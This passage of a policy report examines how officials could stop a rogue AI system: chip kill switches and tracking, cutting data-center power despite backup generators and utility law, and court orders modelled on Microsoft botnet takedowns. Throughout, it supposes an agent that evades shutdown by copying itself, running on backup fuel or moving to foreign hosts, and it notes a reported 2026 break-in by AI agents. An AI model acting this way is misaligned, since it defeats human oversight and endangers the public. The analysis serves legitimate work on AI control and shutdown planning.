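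If the measure becomes law, the Commerce Department will have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The version Newsroom America describes would allow facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. None of these would stop a chip from running. The rules also would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, including those at Colossus 1 and Amazon's Project Rainier.

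### ASML, TSMC and the machines that make chips

The best-known claim that chip industry hardware can be disabled remotely is about factory equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon wafers. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could disable these machines if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could do so remotely. Neither company has publicly demonstrated this ability.

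ASML can control its products after a sale much more easily than Nvidia can. It has sold only a few hundred of these machines, each about the size of a bus, and knows where they are. The machines also need regular maintenance and spare parts from ASML. If ASML stopped supporting a machine, it would probably break down before long, whereas an Nvidia chip could run for years without support.

US lawmakers are trying to use this dependence against China. The MATCH Act, another measure that Scott agreed to attach to the defense bill, would require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines in China. Negotiators softened an earlier version that would have banned the servicing outright, according to Faisal.

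Disabling TSMC's machines would do almost nothing to stop a dangerous AI system quickly. Data centers would keep running on the chips they had, and chips that had already left the factory would still arrive. The effect would resemble withholding new chips from every customer at once, limiting how far AI companies could expand over the following months and years.

### Whether customers would turn to other suppliers

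Nvidia warns that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Supporters of tracking also worry about losing customers, but they blame broad export restrictions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the Chip Security Act, argues that these restrictions push buyers toward Chinese chips, and that location checks would let the government approve more sales. Neither side appears to have sales data that isolate the effect of hardware controls.

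China is the closest thing to a test of whether suspected kill switches hurt chip sales, but the evidence is weak. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. Suspicion of the H20 may have reduced sales, but so may repeated changes to US export rules and the Chinese government's efforts to steer companies toward domestic suppliers. The H20 was suspected even though it had no known kill switch, so a company cannot avoid suspicion just by leaving one out.

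Buyers elsewhere seem willing to accept some monitoring when it helps them get chips. International Computer Concepts, a US company that sells Nvidia systems, has a regional hub in Malaysia. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that the new US export rules were "another hurdle" but that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved. Neoclouds that hand over their customer lists also do so to get chips. They have few alternatives while chips are scarce, and switching to AMD or Google would not help much if a US law covered every American chip designer.

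ASML's experience is only weak evidence. Two years after the reports about remote shutdowns, ASML still expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. But the reports were about machines that it has never been allowed to sell there, and Chinese chipmakers have few other places to buy the older models.

Location checks alone are therefore unlikely to drive away many customers while demand exceeds supply. Customers would be much less willing to accept an off switch, especially a foreign government that did not want its AI systems to depend on decisions by the US government or Nvidia. Such a government could stockpile older Nvidia chips that lack license checks while it looked for another supplier, and a later shutdown would not affect those chips.

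## Cutting the electricity

Chips that nobody can disable remotely still need electricity. Engineers can cut a data center's grid connection within minutes, but US law lets almost nobody do so on the grounds that a program is dangerous. Many sites would also keep running on their own power.

### Who can open the switch

A 300 MW data center usually connects to the high-voltage transmission network through its own substation. Staff in a utility's control room can remotely open the substation's circuit breakers, which disconnects the whole site. Smaller sites connect to local distribution lines, and the utility may have to send a crew to disconnect them.

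A regional grid operator generally doesn't own the wires. PJM Interconnection, the largest in the United States, covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. If it runs short of power, it has to instruct the companies that own the wires to disconnect customers.

| Who | What it can do | Usual grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Local utility | Disconnect the site from its lines | Unpaid bills, electrical hazards, tampering, breach of the service agreement |
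| Transmission owner (often the same company) | Open the breakers at the site's substation | Equipment faults, crew safety, an instruction from the grid operator |
| Grid operator | Instruct the wire owners to cut customers off | A power shortage or a threat to the grid's stability |
| Data center operator | Open its own breakers and stop its own generators | Its own decision, subject to its contracts with tenants |

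Normally, only the data center operator can turn off both the grid supply and the backup. It can also cut power to a single room or row of servers. The utility's only customer at the site is usually the operator, so it cannot disconnect an individual tenant.

A contract can give a utility more grounds for reducing a site's power. The contract for OpenAI's planned 3.2 GW data center near Savannah, Georgia, includes 1 GW of "flexible demand response", which means using less grid power when demand peaks. *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* (Lutz, 2026) reports that this is the first such provision the utility Southern has put in a data center contract. The provision is meant to reduce peak demand, so it would not obviously let Southern reduce the site's power because of what a model was doing.

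### The duty to serve

An electric utility usually has a monopoly in its territory. In return, it must serve every customer there who pays and follows its rules, on terms that a state commission or other public body oversees. Those terms, known as a tariff, list the reasons the utility may disconnect a customer. The reasons vary by state, but most concern money or wiring.

Suppose a state official phones a utility and explains that an AI agent in a local data center is breaking into hospitals. The data center has paid its bills, its equipment is working properly and it is drawing the amount of power it said it would. The tariff probably has a clause on hazardous conditions, but utilities wrote those clauses for faults that could start a fire or electrocute a line worker. Some tariffs also allow disconnection for illegal use or on the order of a public authority. To disconnect the data center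 on those grounds, the utility would need evidence of a crime or a valid order in addition to the phone call.

The utility also has little reason to take the risk. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 300 MW site running constantly would pay it about $158 million a year. Tariffs often protect utilities from lawsuits over accidental outages, but may not cover a deliberate disconnection later found to be wrongful.

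Customers of a publicly owned utility may have constitutional protection too. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that customers had a property interest in continued service because Tennessee law let the utility cut them off only for cause. The utility therefore had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before disconnecting them. The same utility now serves SpaceX's Colossus 1. In an emergency, courts allow public bodies to act first and hear objections later, but the utility would still need a legal ground for disconnecting the site.

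Cities have occasionally cut off power because of what people were doing inside a building. In August 2020, Los Angeles mayor Eric Garcetti authorized the city-owned utility to shut off water and power at properties that repeatedly hosted large parties during the Covid-19 pandemic. The city soon did so at a house in the Hollywood Hills. But it had public health orders to enforce, and its procedure gave the utility 48 hours to shut off service. Most Americans get their electricity from investor-owned utilities, which a mayor does not control.

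### Why officials could not act in time

Colgan and colleagues concluded in an October 2026 Brown University white paper that neither federal nor state officials could cut a runaway system's power both quickly and lawfully. The obstacle is mainly legal, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Electricity law has no procedure for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and its drafters did not anticipate that a program in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the system could have copied itself elsewhere.

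The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware the agent is using, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about which institutions have the legal authority to act. Colgan and colleagues also argue that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

Their conclusion applies to a moderately dangerous system running on identified hardware. They exclude threats to civilization because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in such a case. That seems realistic. If thousands of people were dying, a utility would probably cut the power at the president's request and deal with the legal questions later. The law is a much bigger obstacle when an agent is doing serious but limited harm, because the utility can reasonably doubt that the danger justifies breaking the rules.

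The concern about backup power is based partly on experience. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power at the site. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. About 60 data centers, which together had been drawing roughly 1,500 MW, automatically disconnected from the grid and switched to their own power to protect their equipment. Staff later reconnected them by hand, which took hours. If a utility had opened the breakers at those sites, it would have triggered the same switch to backup power.

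### What happens after the grid power stops

If a data center with full backup loses grid power, batteries take over immediately. They typically last only a few minutes, but diesel generators usually start and take over the load within about a minute, so programs keep running. The generators then run on fuel stored on site until grid power returns, the fuel runs out or somebody stops them.

A 300 MW site with full backup and enough fuel for 48 hours would use 14.4 million kilowatt-hours in that time. At 0.07 gallons of diesel per kilowatt-hour, its generators would burn about 1 million gallons, or 21,000 gallons an hour. A tanker truck carries about 7,500 gallons, so the operator would need almost three deliveries an hour to run the site indefinitely. The police could easily notice that many trucks and, if they had the authority, stop them.

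But the operator could make the same fuel last much longer by turning off most of the machines. This table assumes that the generators remain equally efficient and that staff can move fuel between tanks. Like the earlier estimates, it also assumes that each copy of a model needs 16 H100 equivalents. Based on OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025, each H100 equivalent uses about 1.1 kilowatts.

| Power still in use | Copies it could run | How long 1 million gallons would last |
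|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | About 17,000 | 2 days |
| 100 MW | About 5,700 | 6 days |
| 30 MW | About 1,700 | 20 days |
| 3 MW | About 170 | 200 days |

Cutting the grid connection would therefore put real pressure on an operator that wanted to keep a large public service running, but it would do very little to stop a single agent, which might need only one generator and a small part of the building. The agent could not easily pump fuel between tanks without human help, but the fuel already connected to its generator would last about two days at full load, which is ample time for it to copy itself elsewhere.

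To turn off a fully backed-up site, somebody has to stop the generators and disconnect the batteries as well as cut the utility supply. That usually means getting the operator's cooperation or sending people into the building. Many server rooms have an emergency power-off button that disconnects the equipment from every source, including the batteries, so anyone the operator allows to reach it can shut the equipment down without the utility's help.

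### AI sites with less backup, or their own power plant

Many AI sites do not have full backup power, because generators for hundreds of megawatts are expensive and a training run can resume from its last saved copy after an outage. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Fairwater data center in Atlanta has no generators or backup batteries for its AI chips, because it had chosen a location with very reliable grid power. If a utility disconnected a site like that, the chips would stop almost at once.

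Other sites back up only part of their load, such as cooling, storage and network equipment. A power cut at those sites would halt the accelerators but leave the model's weights available to copy.

Sites that serve paying customers have more reason to buy full backup power, because an outage interrupts service immediately. Colocation data centers also have more reason to, because their tenants may include banks and hospitals. Colgan and colleagues place their rogue agent in a colocation data center, where cutting the grid supply is least likely to work. A power cut is more likely to stop a giant training site.

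On-site gas plants limit how much of a data center's power an electric utility can cut. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines power SpaceXAI's expansion of Colossus. If turbines supply all of a site's electricity, the electric utility has nothing to disconnect. If they supply half, the operator could keep half its chips running after losing its grid connection.

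Gas plants depend on a pipeline. A data center can store days of diesel in tanks but usually stores little or no gas, so closing a valve could stop the turbines fairly quickly. The site might have batteries or diesel generators for such an interruption. The gas supplier would face much the same legal questions as an electric utility, because it also has contracts and regulated obligations.

Another part of the government may want the site to stay on. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in a lawsuit over the company's gas turbines. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security and disclosed that the military had used xAI's model, Grok, to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war.

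### Existing powers to take data centers off the grid

Texas has unusually explicit rules for cutting off data centers. In June 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed *S.B. No. 6*, which covers large customers on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Before a new customer connects at transmission voltage, its utility must have a procedure, and any equipment needed, to cut that customer's power during "firm load shed", when the grid has run out of power and ERCOT orders outages. The rule exempts some critical customers and covers only sites connected after December 31, 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*.

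The law also lets ERCOT act before it reaches that point. Once it has used nearly all its other options, it can have a utility order certain large sites to run on their own generators or use less power. These are sites with new or expanded connections, generally above 75 MW, whose backup generators can supply at least half their demand. Utility Dive also describes a separate, voluntary program that pays large customers to reduce their use. It requires at least 24 hours' notice, so it would be too slow to help in an AI emergency even if it applied.

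A rogue agent would not trigger any of these powers, because they all depend on a shortage of electricity. If there happened to be a shortage, ERCOT might be tempted to disconnect the agent's data center, but the operator could object that the shortage was a pretext. The law might also allow the operator to switch to backup power instead, which would leave the agent running. The law's main value for stopping AI is that new sites in Texas should have equipment and a procedure for cutting them off, which a future law or court order could use.

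The US Energy Department has acted more often. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue orders during an electricity emergency. In May 2026, during a heat wave, the department authorized PJM to use backup generators at data centers and other major facilities, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). It issued similar orders in June and July. PJM came close to using this authority on the evening of July 2, according to the July 3 order, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). In October, another emergency order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to switch to backup power, according to Combs's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026).

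Zhang (2026), in *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*, described the May order as permission to curtail data centers. That is accurate for the grid, because a data center running on its own generators draws less power from it. But an order of this kind requires those generators to be started, so the computers keep running. Halting a dangerous AI system would require shutting the generators down.

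The department could try to write a different order. Section 202(c) covers emergencies caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or "other causes", and a government lawyer could argue that those other causes include a runaway AI system. But in describing what the secretary may order, the statute refers to the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy", and cutting off power to a particular customer to stop its software is hard to fit under any of those.

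Section 215A of the same act, which Congress added in 2015, might fit better if the agent was attacking the grid. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order emergency measures without a hearing. A malicious electronic attack that threatens equipment essential to the grid can qualify as such an emergency. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario breaks into utilities, so officials might argue that disconnecting its data center would protect the grid. A court could ask whether an AI agent can act maliciously, and whether the break-ins seriously endangered the power supply. The section would not cover an agent that attacked only hospitals or banks. No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency.

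Entergy's warning to Amazon is the clearest recent example of a utility preparing to cut off a large cloud provider. Early in 2026, Entergy officials in Mississippi told Amazon that they would have to start taking its data centers off the grid at peak times to protect other customers' supply, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*. Amazon then reworked the automatic systems that switch its data centers to backup sources such as gas generators.

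Entergy was evidently willing to confront one of its largest customers, but over an ordinary problem that a utility has the duty and expertise to manage. It would have no similar expertise in judging an AI model. The warning also gave Amazon time to prepare, and a data center that switches smoothly to its own power is harder to shut down from outside.

PJM proposed a more general arrangement, under which new data centers could connect without bringing new power supplies if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). In October 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, rejected most of the plan. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. The decision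 left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A grid operator that proposed a special rule for dangerous AI would probably meet the same objections, and it would find it harder to explain how the rule related to the grid.

### Using the grid connection as leverage

Electricity may be more useful for controlling large training sites before they open than for stopping them in an emergency. A 300 MW site needs land, transformers, a substation and usually a utility's permission to connect, which can take years to get. Until the site is connected, officials and utilities have leverage over the developer.

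They could use that period to require a list of the site's backup generators, a contact who is always available, and a tested way to turn off the accelerators without turning off everything else. Texas already requires large customers to disclose substantial backup generation. A utility could ask for the rest without judging whether a particular model was safe. Another authority would decide that, and the utility would only need to know how to act on the decision.

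A utility's rules can also treat one kind of computing differently from another. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's public utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining that uses at least 50 kilowatts. A customer that connects for another purpose and turns out to be mining can face different connection costs. Dangerous AI would be harder to define in such a rule than mining is.

Developers may accept some of these conditions because they get faster connections in return. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that grid operators filed new proposals with FERC in November 2026 for connecting large customers, and that some of the proposals focus on flexible power use. Training suits such arrangements fairly well because a developer can pause it. An operator that regularly reduces a site's power use has also shown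 that it can turn machines off on request.

The leverage is weaker over sites already connected to the grid, and it disappears for a site that builds its own gas plant and never connects. Strict conditions on connection would presumably push more developers toward gas. One copy of a model also uses less than 20 kilowatts, too little for a utility to notice, so energy rules are a poor way to catch an escaped agent running on a small cluster. They are still a plausible way to prepare for halting a large training run.

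### What a sudden cutoff does to other customers

A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, power plants briefly produce too much electricity, and the grid's frequency and local voltage rise. Operators then have to reduce generation. If they react too slowly, or the loss is too large, power plants may disconnect to avoid damage, which can turn the surplus into a shortage.

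The 2024 incident in Virginia showed that a big grid can absorb a fairly large loss of demand. Frequency and voltage rose when 1,500 MW dropped off, and operators had to adjust equipment to bring the voltage down, but the grid did not collapse. Losing one 300 MW site would be a much smaller shock, equal to about 0.2% of the peak demand of almost 163,000 MW that PJM forecast for July 2, 2026.

Suddenly cutting power to a data center is riskier when the site is larger or the grid is smaller. OpenAI's Savannah site would draw 3.2 GW at full capacity, more than twice the Virginia loss. The main Texas grid is largely separate from its neighbors, and its operator, ERCOT, has estimated that it could safely lose only about 2.6 GW of demand at once. Cutting off several AI campuses there at the same time could cause blackouts for other customers.

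Engineers could avoid most of this risk by warning the grid operator first and then reducing each site's power in steps over several minutes. A ten-minute delay would rarely matter for a training run. But an agent watching for signs of a shutdown could use that time to copy itself, so officials would have to weigh the danger to the grid against the chance of losing track of the agent.

Cutting the power would most directly harm the site's other tenants. The Energy Department's July order exempted backup generators at hospitals, emergency call centers and air traffic control facilities, among others. But a hospital's records may be on servers in the same commercial data center as the agent. If officials shut off both the grid supply and the generators, those records would go offline too, unless the hospital had another copy running elsewhere. The utility cannot tell from its meter whether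 the building has such tenants, so the data center's operator would have to inform it before anyone cut the power.

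## Getting a court order to take systems offline

A utility that would refuse an official's phone request to disconnect a data center might comply with a judge's order. Companies in the United States already get court orders against criminals' computers, sometimes within a day of suing and before the criminals know about the lawsuit. Microsoft has done this since 2010, and its Digital Crimes Unit brings the lawsuits. By October 2020, the unit had taken part in 23 operations against the domains of malware gangs and state-backed hackers, according to Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020).

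### From investigation to seizure

Many of the unit's targets are botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected with malware. These computers regularly contact the criminals' control servers for instructions, which they find by a domain name or a numerical internet address. Whoever takes over those names and addresses can cut the criminals off from the infected computers.

Investigators start by working out which internet addresses to target. Before acting against the Trickbot botnet in 2020, Microsoft analyzed about 61,000 samples of the malware and watched where infected computers went for instructions. In 2026 it investigated StealC, which steals passwords, and Amadey, which installs other malware. It used AI to link the two so that it could sue the operators of both together for racketeering, according to Clubic's *Microsoft dévoile comment l’IA révolutionne la lutte mondiale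 contre la cybercriminalité* (2026).

On June 10, Microsoft filed a complaint in the federal court in Miami against "John Does 1-5", placeholder names for people it could not yet identify, according to court papers on its *Amadey-StealC* (2026) page. It asked the judge to keep the case secret, because defendants who heard about it could move their servers. It also asked for expedited discovery, which lets a plaintiff demand records early, often to find out who the defendants are.

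The judge issued a temporary restraining order the next day. Microsoft wanted the order to cover registries, which run all the addresses with a particular ending such as .com, and registrars, which sell those addresses to the public. They would have to disable the criminals' domains or transfer them to Microsoft, block changes and preserve the contents as evidence. After a transfer, infected computers usually contact a server that Microsoft controls, called a sinkhole. It sends them no criminal instructions and lets Microsoft see which computers need cleaning.

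On June 24, Microsoft and Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that they had disabled more than 200 control servers. Microsoft published the court papers the same day and notified the defendants electronically, which the judge had allowed. The defendants had 21 days to respond. On July 7 the judge granted a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends.

Defendants in these cases often don't respond. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, a suit over the Necurs botnet, which had infected more than nine million computers, no defendant appeared and Microsoft won by default.

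### What the judge has to find

Microsoft needs a legal claim of its own, so it sues over harm to its customers, software and brand. Its usual claims include unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, misuse of its trademarks under the Lanham Act, and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property). It first added a copyright claim in its case against Trickbot, partly because more countries have copyright laws than computer crime laws.

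In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court set a four-part test for preliminary injunctions, which courts generally apply to temporary restraining orders too. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. To get an order without notifying the defendant, the plaintiff must also provide sworn facts showing that the harm would happen before the defendant could be heard, and its lawyer must explain in writing why the judge should not require notice. An order issued without notice expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it or the defendant agrees to extend it.

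Registries and hosting companies have usually done nothing wrong, so they are not normally defendants. In one complaint, Microsoft (2019) listed the registries for .com, .net and .org as third parties. But under federal rules, an injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and acts in concert with the defendant, which arguably includes a host that keeps serving the defendant after receiving the order.

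Microsoft has also relied on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders that support their other decisions. It did so in the request that led to a 2020 *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause Re Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a judge could use the act to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The company was closely connected to the matter, the FBI needed its help, and the burden was small.

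Judges sometimes question their power to bind companies that are not being sued. In *Oleg Boyko, et al. v. Alexey Kondratiev, et al*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, a businessman asked for an order without notice that would also cover the domain registrar Namecheap, which was not a defendant. The judge made him explain what authority the court had over Namecheap, then granted only part of the request.

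### How much came back

Microsoft obtained its Trickbot order on October 6, 2020, as Bajak (2020) reported in *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet*. The order let Microsoft and its partners disable the control servers' addresses, suspend all services to the operators and block them from leasing more servers. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that by October 18 the company and its partners had disabled 62 of the 69 servers they first identified. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft went back to court for further orders and got 58 of those disabled. In one case a hosting company acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft.

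That was enough to disrupt Trickbot before the US election on November 3, which was Microsoft's immediate aim, but the botnet survived. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims in the 11 months after the takedown. Trickbot was the most common malware they saw in May, June and September 2021. They concluded that taking a botnet down is easier than keeping it down.

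Lumma Stealer, another password-stealing program, recovered faster. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* describes a suit filed in Georgia on May 13, 2025, that led to about 2,300 domains being seized or blocked. Microsoft had found 394,000 infected computers in the previous two months. Lumma's operators began rebuilding within weeks, and from June through July the number of accounts they targeted returned to its usual level, according to the security company Trend Micro. Microsoft said the Justice Department had seized Lumma's central command structure, but SC Media reports that an attempt to seize the central server failed, so the operators could start restoring the service immediately.

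Lumma declined markedly later in 2025, after someone published the identities of its alleged core members. Trend Micro found that many of Lumma's customers moved to rival services, including StealC, which Microsoft took down in June 2026.

The most recent takedown appears to be Microsoft's, announced on October 14, 2026, against YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man, three services that helped Chinese criminals send fraudulent messages. Microsoft seized their domains under a US court order and disabled more than 20,000 accounts connected to YAM Store, according to *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). It is too early to know how much of that activity will return.

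### The suit over stolen access to AI models

Microsoft has used this procedure against people misusing AI. In July 2024 it discovered that a group it calls Storm-2139 was using stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI Service. The group bypassed the service's safeguards and resold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

Microsoft revoked the stolen access itself, because the models ran on its own machines. According to teiss, it needed a court only to seize a website that was central to the group's operation but outside Microsoft's control. It sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court in December 2024 and got an order to seize the site. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members began blaming each other after the court unsealed the case in January. By February, Microsoft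 had named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

The suit therefore shows more about identifying the people behind an abuse than about stopping a model. Microsoft did not try to shut the models down, because its lawful customers were also using them. It was also slow to sue, filing about five months after it discovered the break-in.

### No-IP, June 2014

The worst known failure of this method involved No-IP, a company that gives fixed names to home computers and cameras whose numerical addresses keep changing. Most of its customers used the service lawfully, but some criminals used it to maintain contact with infected computers.

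Microsoft sued in Nevada without telling No-IP, and the judge gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains. EFF, a digital rights group, explains that Microsoft planned to use its own servers to block the criminals' hostnames and pass everyone else's traffic through. This failed, and about four million hostnames went offline. A No-IP representative told Krebs on Security (2014) that Microsoft had been after only about 2,000 bad sites.

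Microsoft had told the judge that No-IP consistently failed to deal with abuse. No-IP replied that it first heard of Microsoft's concerns at 7 a.m. on June 30, when someone brought the court order to its chief executive's door. If No-IP had been at the hearing, it could have disputed Microsoft's claim and might have warned the judge that Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the traffic.

Microsoft returned the domains within days. In July it settled with No-IP's parent company and accepted that the company had not knowingly helped the criminals. Microsoft was still getting secret orders without notice in 2026, so the law does not seem to have changed. But Microsoft seems to choose its targets more carefully. The Trickbot and Lumma orders covered servers and domains that it had linked to the criminals, not a legitimate company's whole service. When Trickbot turned out to be using infected home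 routers as servers, internet providers worked on cleaning the routers without interrupting their owners' connections.

### Who could sue over a rogue AI system

A hospital would have good grounds to sue if an AI agent were operating in its network without permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows private suits over unauthorized access that causes at least $5,000 in losses in a year or interferes with medical care. A cloud company could sue if the agent used stolen credentials to rent its machines, much as Microsoft sued members of the cybercrime group Storm-2139. A developer could sue over stolen weights, which are probably trade secrets.

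It is much less clear who could sue over a dangerous model that has harmed nobody. Federal courts require an injury that has happened or is imminent, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court rejected a suit that rested on a chain of possible future events. A prediction that a model might escape and then attack someone looks like such a chain. The model's cloud provider could ask a court to confirm that its contract allows it to suspend service, but a ruling would usually take months.

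The plaintiff also needs a defendant, and an AI system cannot be one because it is not a legal person. If a company deployed the agent, the plaintiff can sue the company but, as in a criminal case, would normally have to show that the unauthorized access was intentional. That would be easier if the company had learned of the attack and left the agent running.

A negligence claim requires only a failure to take reasonable care, not intent. Microsoft made this claim against No-IP, and the judge found that Microsoft was likely to win, according to Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014). Techdirt objected that laws and past cases protect service providers from liability for what their users do. The judge had not heard that argument from No-IP, so the ruling only weakly supports a similar case against an AI company.

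If the agent has escaped and nobody is operating it, the plaintiff could sue "John Does" on the theory that somebody launched it or is helping it. That might be enough for an emergency order, but a judge could ask whether any such person exists. Trademark owners can sometimes sue a domain name itself when they cannot find or sue its owner, but no similar law seems to let a private plaintiff sue a running program. The safest approach might be to name the company hosting the agent as a defendant, even if it has done nothing wrong, so that the court has a defendant it can order to stop the machines.

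### Why a model is harder to seize than a botnet

Suppose a frontier developer's model is running in a rented data center and a judge transfers the developer's domain name to Microsoft. People can no longer reach the chatbot through that address, but the chips keep running and the weights remain in the data center. To halt the model, a court would have to order the cloud provider to stop the machines.

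| | Criminal botnet | Model under a paying customer's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the order has to reach | Domains and control servers | Accelerators and stored copies of the weights |
| Effect of seizing the domain | Criminals may lose control of the infected computers | Users lose access; the model keeps running |
| Who else loses service | Few people, if the targeting is accurate | Possibly millions of lawful users |
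| Whether the defendant comes to court | Rarely | Almost certainly, with lawyers |

Such orders have some precedent. The Trickbot order suspended all hosting services to the operators. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft got a court order against Fox Tempest, a group that sold criminals a way to make malware look like legitimate software, and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. Cloud companies rent out millions of these machines, each a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. However, Fox Tempest was not a legitimate customer with a business to defend.

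A provider that agrees the system is dangerous can usually suspend the account under its contract without going to court. An order is more useful when the provider refuses, or when it wants legal protection in case the customer sues. Some electricity tariffs allow disconnection on a public authority's order, so a court order might also give a utility the legal grounds it lacks. The utility could still object that it only sells power to the building and is too remote from the dispute. An order directed at Amazon, Google and Microsoft together would also reduce their antitrust risk.

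A paying customer is likely to contest the order. If the judge issued it without notice to the customer, the customer can ask the judge to cancel it, generally after giving the plaintiff two days' notice. Private plaintiffs also normally have to post security to cover the losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The amount can be small in a botnet case, but an order switching off the machines in SpaceX's deal with Anthropic would idle about $575 million worth of rented computing over 14 days, before counting lost sales. A plaintiff such as a hospital probably could not post that much. The judge could lower the amount, but a wrongly restrained company can generally recover no more than the security, so Anthropic would bear most of the loss.

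### Whether a court could keep up

Microsoft got its order against Amadey and StealC in one day, but it had spent much longer preparing. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft had known about Fox Tempest since September 2025, eight months before the takedown. A hospital with clear logs of an attack could prepare much faster because it would not need to map a criminal network.

A plaintiff seeking a shutdown order would have to identify the right machines. After the July 2026 break-in by AI agents, Hugging Face could have sued unnamed defendants without knowing that the agents belonged to OpenAI. It could then have demanded Modal's records, but these would have identified only the owner of the application the agents had used. An order to shut down the application would have removed one of the agents' tools but left the agents running.

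An agent that keeps copying itself would be even harder to shut down. The average number of extra copies running at any time is the number started per hour multiplied by how many hours each one lasts. Microsoft once found a new Trickbot server, chose a legal method and shut it down in less than three hours. At that speed, an agent that started one new copy an hour would have about three extra copies running, and one that started ten an hour would have about 30. If every host shut down each copy in six minutes, the second agent would have about one.

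Trickbot's operators tried to add 59 servers in about 12 days, or roughly five a day. If each stayed up for three hours, fewer than one would have been running on average. Copies of a frontier model would be harder to set up, because each might need 16 accelerators. But a judge who had to approve every new address would quickly fall behind even a moderately fast agent. In Microsoft's suit against Strontium, a Russian hacking group, the judge partly solved this problem by appointing a special master, an outside expert who could rule on new domains. A similar arrangement could let a plaintiff act against new copies of an agent without returning to the judge each time.

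### Hosts in other countries

US courts can reach much foreign activity through American companies. Microsoft argued in its *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) against Storm-2139 that the Virginia court had authority over the foreign defendants partly because they had used .org and .net domains, whose registries are in Reston, Virginia. The defendants had also used an Amazon server in the state. A court with authority over Amazon can also order it to stop machines in its foreign data centers, although local law might forbid Amazon to comply.

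A US court order does not work against a foreign host that has no US business. Duo, citing data from the security company Intel 471, reports that Trickbot's operators still controlled a few servers in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan after Microsoft's first action against them. Lumma moved some of its operations to Selectel, a Russian cloud company.

A cooperative foreign court can help take down systems hosted outside the United States. In January 2026 Microsoft got orders in both Florida and the United Kingdom against RedVDS, a service with a British host that rented cheap virtual machines to criminals. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* describes this as the company's first civil action outside the United States. By March, RedVDS had lost more than 95% of its infrastructure, according to Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition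 in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA*. Lumma turned to a Russian host and recovered, which suggests that a host's location can matter more than the number of domains seized.

Frontier AI may be somewhat easier to reach with a court order than botnets are, because American companies own most of the world's accelerators. But an agent needs only a small cluster, and it could look for one in a country where no court would act.

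### Whether a one-sided hearing is much of a check

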